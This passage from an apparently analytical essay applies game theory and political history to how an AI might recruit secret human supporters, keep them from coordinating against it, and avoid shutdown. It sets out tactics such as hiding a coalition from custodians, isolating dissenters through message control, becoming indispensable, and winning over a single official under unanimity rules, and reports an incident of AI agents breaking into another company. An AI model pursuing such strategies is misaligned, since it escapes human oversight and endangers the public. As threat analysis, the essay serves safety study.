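Private conversations would work against this. Myerson also considers a leader who deals with each captain separately, so that none of them can tell whether he has cheated the others. In the numerical example, such a leader can't credibly recruit anyone if his rivals have more than about twelve captains. He would be tempted to drop some of his captains after winning, and the rest would go into the next battle without knowing how few they were. An AI that talked privately with ten thousand supporters would be in the same position, even if it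 sounded sincere to each of them.

An AI could publish its promises and let its supporters tell one another whether it had kept them, but not if it had to hide the coalition from its custodians. Myerson similarly thought that al-Qaeda's strength might depend on having a safe base where members could meet their leaders together. An AI's secret supporters might never learn one another's names. This would protect them from informers, but if the AI cheated one of them, the others wouldn't know.

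An AI could easily recruit people online, which would make this worse. A leader who can freely replace his captains has no reason to pay the old ones, so Myerson expected the court to supervise his recruiting. If an AI had thirty supporters, they would need to know that it was not already recruiting others to replace them.

Stalin is an obvious counterexample, since he killed many of his own supporters and stayed in power until he died. Myerson answers that an established tyrant can make his courtiers too suspicious of one another to act together, but that they would not have helped him to power if they had foreseen this. A digital actor might also start with an open court and later read its members' messages, spread rumours among them and take back the keys, so its weakness makes its promises credible only as long as supporters expect it to stay weak.

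### Payment held by somebody else

Escrow can partly replace trust. The payer deposits money with a third party, who hands it over when the work is finished. Suppose someone wants an expected reward of at least 60 for a job. If he thinks there is a 40 percent chance that an AI will pay, the AI has to promise him 150. If escrow raises that chance to 90 percent, 67 is enough.

Escrow works well for a job with a clear end, such as delivering a computer, but badly for political loyalty, because the escrow agent would have to judge whether a colonel had done his best to support a coup. Courts generally refuse to enforce agreements to commit crimes, and an agent who knowingly held the money for one could go to prison. Escrow also requires the AI to have the money already. If Myerson's ruler wanted to guarantee each of 30 captains 2.5 a year from a fund earning 5 percent, he would have to deposit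 1,500, which is almost seventeen years of the island's revenue.

A *smart contract* is a program that pays out automatically when certain conditions are met, without a bank's approval. It runs on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly. But the program can't detect whether an officer refused to arrest someone, so a person or another system has to supply that information. If the AI supplies it, supporters still have to trust the AI. If somebody else does, that person becomes a target for bribes.

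People can also overrule a smart contract if enough of them agree to. In June 2016, someone used a flaw in the code of The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain, to take about $50 million worth of Ethereum's currency. The program had run as written, but a month later most of Ethereum's users switched to a version of the record that returned the money to the investors. Even without such a switch, the companies that issue some popular digital currencies, including Tether, can freeze coins when a court or the police ask.

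An AI might not always need money to reward people. Basu described what Indians call a man of influence, who can get people telephone lines or school places out of turn although he controls neither. Suppose three officials each control one kind of permit, and each wants a permit that the next one controls. Each gains 2.5 from getting that permit and loses 1 to guilt for every permit he gives away as a favour. The man of influence asks each official for two permits, passes one to the official who wants it and keeps the other. Each official ends up 0.5 better off, and the man of influence has three permits without having given up anything of his own.

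An AI would be well suited to finding such chains of favours among thousands of people. The officials comply because each believes that the man of influence can get the others to comply, so he is another kind of hub. But the chain breaks if one official refuses, and two officials who each want what the other has don't need him. If officials are willing to take bribes openly, they can exchange favours for money instead, and no middleman keeps a share. Basu also admitted that his model does not explain how anyone becomes a man of influence.

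### How reliable an AI's word is

Supporters would also want to know whether AI systems keep their promises, and the record so far is poor. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, asked AI models to do things such as remind the user to pay the rent tomorrow. When four small models had no tools for doing this, 45.9 percent of their answers either promised something impossible or claimed to have done it already. Comparison with human judgements suggests that the true figure could be as low as 31.5 percent. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, failed in only 4.4 percent of its answers, mainly because it usually declined, though it also judged the answers.

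These failures look more like ignorance than dishonesty, because the failure rate fell to 25 percent when the researchers told the small models that they could act only when a user wrote to them. But some impossible promises would be harder for a ruler to avoid. One type in the study is a promise that somebody else will act, such as a colleague calling back, when the model has no way to arrange it. A digital actor's promises of offices, pensions and protection would also all depend on other people.

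An agent can also break a promise that it is able to keep. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined 525 promises to send money or goods that AI agents made to one another by email in simulated business competitions. The agents kept about a third of them. They kept 31.5 percent of the promises in neutral emails and 56.9 percent of those in emails that the study classed as misaligned, although only 58 promises were in misaligned emails. It is unclear how often the agents forgot and how often they changed their minds. Tang and colleagues also cite work by Shi and others that found that leading models broke public promises when they gained by it.

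Better models may do better, as GPT-6.1 Sol did. But no one in either experiment risked anything because an AI had promised to reward them. It is also hard to tell an AI that means to keep its word from one that only says so. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI agents could win one another's trust by committing themselves to shared values, but lists as an open question how to stop agents from falsely claiming such commitments.

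An AI would have trouble relying on human promises too. It is not a legal person, so it can't sue a supporter who takes its money and does nothing. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses how people could make believable promises to an AI that has hidden aims but is too weak to take over. It suggests putting the AI's payment in a foundation whose trustees would look after the AI's interests. They could keep most of the money in escrow until people could check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The trustees would have to be people who wouldn't side with the company, and a digital actor would depend on them as one more set of custodians.

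Redwood Research also points out that an AI normally forgets a negotiation when it ends. Its developers could add a summary of the negotiation to later conversations or train the AI on documents about the deal. Both methods let the developers control what the AI remembers, so they could presumably also teach it about a promise it never made.

Copying an AI raises the question of which copies are bound by a promise. If one of a thousand running copies promises a supporter a ministry, the others may not know about it. If people treat all the copies as one actor, every copy could lose its reputation over a single broken promise, which would give them a strong reason to make sure the others keep their word. But a copy that is about to shut down has little reputation to lose if people treat it as a separate actor.

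Retraining is probably the greater difficulty. Suppose a company replaces its model twice a year, and each new version has a 95 percent chance of honouring the promises of the one before. A promise due in five years then has about a 60 percent chance of surviving all ten replacements. Companies and governments keep paying old debts after their leaders change because courts, lenders and voters hold the organisation responsible. A digital actor would need supporters who could hold its successors responsible, and they would have to agree on which successor that should be.

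## Whether supporters or opponents could act together against it

Supporters whom an AI had cheated could punish it only if enough of them acted together. The ten officers in the earlier example were identical, so either all of them refused or none did. Real people differ in how many others they want to join them before they take a risk, and small differences in that number can decide whether a revolt happens.

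### A hundred people in a square

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might break out. Each has a *threshold*, the number of others he must see rioting before he joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another has 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins him, then the person with threshold 2 joins them, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

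If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks his window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one participant. Granovetter imagined newspapers blaming the first riot on a crowd of radicals and describing the second crowd as solid citizens who had watched a demented troublemaker, even though 99 of the 100 people were the same. Each crowd's behavior was poor evidence of its members' attitudes, and universal obedience to an AI would be equally poor evidence that its supporters were content.

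Two groups with the same average threshold can behave very differently. Suppose thresholds are normally distributed with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, about 4 people in 100 end up rioting. If it is 13, almost everyone does, because the wider spread means a few more people need very little encouragement.

Real people don't follow their thresholds this exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let chance affect each decision. In one version of their model, someone who wants to see two rioters before joining has a 45 percent chance of joining after seeing only one, so the gap in Granovetter's second crowd would probably not stop the riot for long. They found that a little randomness made the outcome depend less on any one member. It could also start a revolt in a group where nobody was willing to go first, especially a large one.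 If each supporter of an AI has a 1 percent chance of openly defying it on a given day, through a mistake or bad temper, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent with ten supporters and almost 100 percent with a thousand.

People may also hold back because they hope others will take the risk. In a model by the political scientist Susanne Lohmann, a regime falls if enough people join a revolt, and everyone then gains 1, including those who didn't join. Each person who joins suffers a loss, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only he knows how large his would be. He joins if that loss is smaller than the chance that his joining will decide the outcome.

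When two of three people must join, everyone with a cost below one half can sensibly join. If each of the other two joins with probability one half, there is a 50 percent chance that exactly one of them does, which makes the third person's choice decisive. When six of ten people must join, the same assumption gives each person only about a 25 percent chance of being decisive. People with costs between 0.25 and 0.5 therefore drop out, which lowers the chance further, and more people drop out until nobody is left.

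Yet large crowds do form. Organisers can sometimes get people to join by rewarding those who come or shaming those who don't, but Saxonberg (1999), in *The 'Velvet Revolution' and the Limits of Rational Choice Models*, argued that this could hardly have worked in Czechoslovakia in 1989. The demonstrations took place after working hours, and people seldom marched to them from their workplaces, so nobody could check who had stayed at home. Presumably many went because they wanted to be there. An AI that predicted its supporters' behaviour only from what each stood to gain might miss this motive.

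### Why revolts take people by surprise

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) explains why revolutions often surprise even the people who start them. In its model, people choose which side to support in public by considering how others will treat them and how much they dislike hiding their views. They ignore what would be best for the country because one person's choice hardly affects it. Supporting the opposition becomes more rewarding as the opposition grows. Someone who hates the government may therefore support it in public for years, then change sides within days when the opposition looks a little stronger, which makes the opposition look stronger to the next person.

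Iran is Kuran's best example. In September 1977, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. In spring 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who led the revolution, privately told his associates that the Shah would put down the unrest. In December, a month before the Shah fled, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired.

A few months after Kuran's paper appeared, the communist governments of Eastern Europe collapsed, again surprising almost everyone. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people demonstrated in Leipzig, East Germany. *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* notes that no group organised the demonstration and neither the government nor the army tried to crush it. People could find one another without an organiser because smaller crowds had been forming after the Monday prayers at a church in the city centre. *Nonviolent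 Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* considers the waves of people leaving the country illegally as important as the demonstrations. People who left showed the others what they thought of the government, even if they had never dared to criticise it.

The theory is easier to apply after a revolution than before one, because nobody can observe what people are hiding. But afterwards, people have a reason to claim that they had always opposed the old government. Still, East Germany suggests that surveillance might not be enough to protect an AI. Its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and even more informers, and knew a great deal about the opposition, but could not save the government.

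### Coups and the radio station

A coup requires far fewer people than a revolution, but its participants face a similar problem of coordination. In *Seizing Power*, Singh argued that a coup is a coordination game among officers. He studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which succeeded, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They wanted to be on the winning side and felt responsible for their soldiers.

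Plotters therefore have to convince officers that the coup has already succeeded, which Singh called "making a fact". This is why they try to seize the main broadcasting station. Announcing that the whole army has joined is more useful than a speech about the government's crimes that leaves officers unsure who is winning. Every officer who hears the announcement knows that the others are hearing it too, so it can become true even if it was a lie when it was broadcast.

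Public opinion of military rule may be a poor predictor of coups. In Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, the reviewer had once argued that a coup in Lesotho was unlikely because most citizens rejected military rule. After an exchange with Singh, she conceded that she was mistaken.

Singh also found that coups by senior officers succeed more often. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) found a large gap in success rates in its own data on 477 attempts from 1950 to 2017.

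| Who led the coup | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Officers in the political elite | 191 | 76.4% |
| Other officers | 286 | 29% |

Plotters were classified by political position as well as rank. Colonel Nasser was counted as an outsider when he helped overthrow Egypt's king in 1952, but as an insider when he pushed aside General Naguib in 1954, because by then he belonged to the ruling junta.

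Singh's explanation is that people are more likely to believe a general when he claims that the army is behind him. Sutton (2016), in *Seizing Power*, a review of the book, objected that higher rank may simply bring more force. *When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) raised a different problem, that plotters choose when to act. A plotter who would gain 10 from success and lose 10 from failure moves as soon as his chance of success passes 50 percent, whether he has waited a month or ten years. A success rate near one half may therefore reflect how much risk plotters accept and be a poor measure of how strong governments are.

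If Singh is mostly right, a digital actor that carried an army's messages would be better placed than a radio station. It could tell every officer, before the plotters had finished their announcement, that the others had stayed loyal. But The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that some coups failed even though the plotters held the broadcaster, and in Turkey in 2016 the president reached viewers through another channel. Orbach thinks controlling every channel is nearly impossible in a modern country.

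Orbach also thought Singh gave too little weight to beliefs, since seven of his eight case studies came from Ghana. In February 1936, more than a thousand Japanese soldiers occupied central Tokyo, and some senior generals seemed ready to side with them. Emperor Hirohito took little part in daily government, but he ordered the army to put the rebellion down and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it. Officers who considered him divine could not openly defy him, and the rebellion collapsed within days. An AI might stop a plot in the same way if its followers revered it, but if they merely found it useful, it would have to convince them that it was winning.

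### When soldiers change sides

Opponents who cannot organise a coup may try mass protest. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. The mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and the violent ones 26 percent. In a 2008 article, they estimated that a nonviolent campaign was about 46 times more likely to succeed if members of the security forces defected. The 46 must refer to odds rather than probability, since many campaigns succeeded without such defections.

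Some of that relationship probably runs the other way, because soldiers are more willing to change sides when they think the government is about to fall. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley pointed out in 2018 that many campaigns the two researchers classified as nonviolent included riots and stone-throwing. Small protests that failed early are also easy to miss, which would make nonviolent resistance look more successful than it is.

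The success rate of nonviolent campaigns has since fallen. Chenoweth wrote in 2020 that fewer than 34 percent had succeeded since 2010, compared with 8 percent of violent ones. She gave as one possible reason that movements had come to rely on digital organising, which can gather crowds quickly but also makes it easier for governments to watch them.

A digital actor has no soldiers, but the people who carry out its punishments can still defect. In January 2001, during mass protests, the commanders of the Philippine army said they would no longer follow President Joseph Estrada's orders, and he lost office without a battle. If the banks, managers and officers who acted on an AI's instructions announced together that they would stop, its other followers would have little to fear from it.

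### Keeping supporters apart

An AI that carried most of its supporters' messages might learn of their doubts long before they protested. To keep Granovetter's first crowd from growing, it would only have to offer a better job to the person with threshold 1, who joins once one other person has. But it would first have to find him, and people who know their ruler reads their messages learn to write loyal ones, so Kuran's hidden opponents would conceal their views from the AI as well.

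The best evidence on what a government can do by controlling messages comes from studies of Chinese censorship. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before the censors could remove them, then checked which ones disappeared. Posts that harshly criticised officials often stayed up. The censors mostly removed posts about events that might bring people into the streets, even if the posts supported the government. In an experiment published in 2014, the same researchers posted their own texts on 100 Chinese sites and found a similar pattern.

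A government that works this way lets people complain and tries to stop them from acting together, as the threshold model implies it should. But Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu (2017) found that censors had left up a great many posts about strikes and protests on Weibo, China's main microblogging service, and suggested that the government used them to learn about local problems. Censorship can also backfire. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts (2018) found that when China suddenly blocked Instagram in 2014, many users got software to evade the block and then used it to reach other banned sites.

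In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against the country's Covid restrictions after a deadly fire in Ürümqi. Many held up blank sheets of paper, which had no words to censor, but people understood what they meant. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, though the economic cost and the spread of the virus also gave it reason to do so.

An AI could listen to each supporter's complaints in private, sympathise, and tell him that hardly anyone else feels that way. A human censor has too little time for this. An officer who believed the AI would go on obeying. But like the court that announced speed limits, the AI would lose its credibility if it said the same thing whatever the facts were. It would sometimes have to admit that others were unhappy, which would encourage the supporters it was trying to keep obedient to act against it.

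Good information could also help an AI decide whom to punish. Capozza's model implies that selective terror protects a regime while indiscriminate terror brings it down, presumably because people who expect to be punished however they behave lose little by rebelling. If an AI identified plotters accurately, everyone else would still have a reason to stay loyal, whereas frequent false accusations would give them a common grievance.

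Shulman went further when he told Patel that an AI could watch everyone through the cameras and microphones in their smartphones and detect a rebellion immediately. But he was imagining an AI that governments had already surrendered to and that could use force against anyone. A digital actor that discovered a plot would still have to ask someone, possibly one of the plotters, to make the arrests.

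### Meeting in person and going to the police

Supporters can leave their phones at home and talk in person. This is slow, and each of them risks confiding in an informer, but colleagues who have known each other for years can often tell whether they are serious. Such conversations would threaten an AI less if it had recruited strangers in different countries than if it governed through the staff of a single ministry.

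Supporters who thought they were following a person might leave together if they learned that their leader was an AI, because the news would give them all the same reason to leave on the same day. The news would have to be public, so that each supporter knew the others had heard it. The AI could deny it, and some followers would believe the denial, as many of Q's readers went on believing after the predicted arrests failed to happen. The news would not give people who had knowingly chosen to follow an AI any new reason to leave.

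Opponents of a digital actor may already have a government they can go to, whereas opponents of a human dictator often have to build an organisation before anyone can join it. The government has police, courts and a well-known telephone number, and people expect one another to obey it. Someone who wants to stop working for the AI can therefore report it to the government without first recruiting others. This advantage is smaller where people distrust the government, and it may disappear if the AI already runs the ministry that should receive the report.

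A government can also make supporters afraid of one another by pardoning whoever reports first. The United States has done this with companies that secretly fix prices. In 1993, the Justice Department made immunity automatic for the first company to confess before an investigation had begun. Applications then rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

Suppose two engineers secretly work for an AI, and the first to report to the police is pardoned. If both stay silent, each gets 5. If only one reports, he gets 3, while the other goes to prison and gets −10. If both report, each is equally likely to have been first, so each averages −3.5. An engineer does best to stay silent unless he thinks there is more than about a 24 percent chance that his colleague will report. With ten engineers, the chance that someone else reports reaches roughly that level if each of the other nine has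 only a 3 percent chance of reporting. Without the pardon, none of them would gain anything by going to the police.

The AI could respond by paying its supporters more, or by recruiting people who had other reasons to avoid the police. It could also recruit in countries that would not prosecute its supporters. A foreign government that wanted the AI's help might protect them. People could then turn to either of two governments, which would tell them different things.

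### Switching it off

Turning off an AI that a country depends on requires more than one person to agree. Someone has to recognise the danger, someone has to have the legal authority to act, and the people who run the machines have to carry out the order.

Even the first step, finding out which AI is responsible, can take time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It then moved to contain them without needing anyone else's permission.

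Days later, two members of Congress introduced a bill for cases where a company could not or would not act. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, says that the Homeland Security Department, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order companies to take emergency action against AI systems that might cause catastrophic harm. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down.

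Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from one of these models, and that defying an emergency shutdown order would cost up to $20 million a day. For a company earning the minimum, the maximum fine is about fifteen times what the model earns in a day. But that fine comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earned more than this from the model would lose more money by shutting it down than by paying, although its directors would have other reasons to obey.

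British MPs proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government shut down data centres and AI systems in an emergency. The powers would cover catastrophic risks to people's lives, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* reports that the government had not endorsed the amendment when MPs tabled it. Lord Clement-Jones later proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine the company if it refuses.

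These proposals let very few people make the decision, which has advantages and dangers. Suppose five officials judge independently whether an AI is dangerous. Each has an 80 percent chance of voting to shut it down if it is dangerous and a 10 percent chance if it is harmless.

| Votes needed for a shutdown | Chance of stopping a dangerous AI | Chance of stopping a harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 99.97% | 41% |
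| Three of five | 94% | 0.9% |
| All five | 33% | 0.001% |

If all five have to agree to a shutdown, the AI can stay on by winning over just one of them, whereas if three votes are enough, it has to win over three. Requiring unanimity would help prevent mistaken shutdowns, but it would also make it easiest for an AI to avoid shutdown.

Officials would also have to consider what everyone else would lose in a shutdown. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the American bill worried businesses that need the systems to keep running. Suppose that leaving a dangerous AI on would do a country 100 units of harm and shutting it down would do 2. The country should shut it down if it thinks there is more than a 2 percent chance that the AI is dangerous. If hospitals and banks come to rely on the AI, so that a shutdown would do 30 units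 of harm, then by the same reasoning officials should wait until the chance is 30 percent. The AI could gain this protection without threatening anyone, just by being useful and having no ready substitute.

Slowing an AI down or suspending it for a day would be less disruptive than a full shutdown, so officials could reasonably do it on weaker evidence. A country could also require hospitals and banks to keep another system ready and practise using it. That would cost money every year, and people would be tempted to stop paying after several years without an emergency.

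Borders make the decision harder still. ITPro's *An AI kill switch only solves half the problem with national security* argues that Britain also needs to rely less on foreign technology. A British minister with these powers could close data centres only in Britain, and a foreign government could cut off a service that British hospitals needed.

If copies of an AI are running in two countries, both countries may have to act to shut it down. Suppose each gains 2 if both act and nothing if neither does. A country that acts alone loses 3, because it gives up the service while the AI keeps running in the other country, which gains 1 from the business that moves there. Each would rather shut the AI down if the other is certain to do so. But a country that doesn't know what the other will do should act only if it thinks the other is more than 75 percent likely to act too.

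If the country that held out gained 3 instead of 1, it would do better to keep the AI running whatever its neighbour did. The neighbour would then have to offer it something in return for a shutdown, or threaten it with sanctions. The AI could also make an offer, and with several countries involved, only one of them would need to accept.
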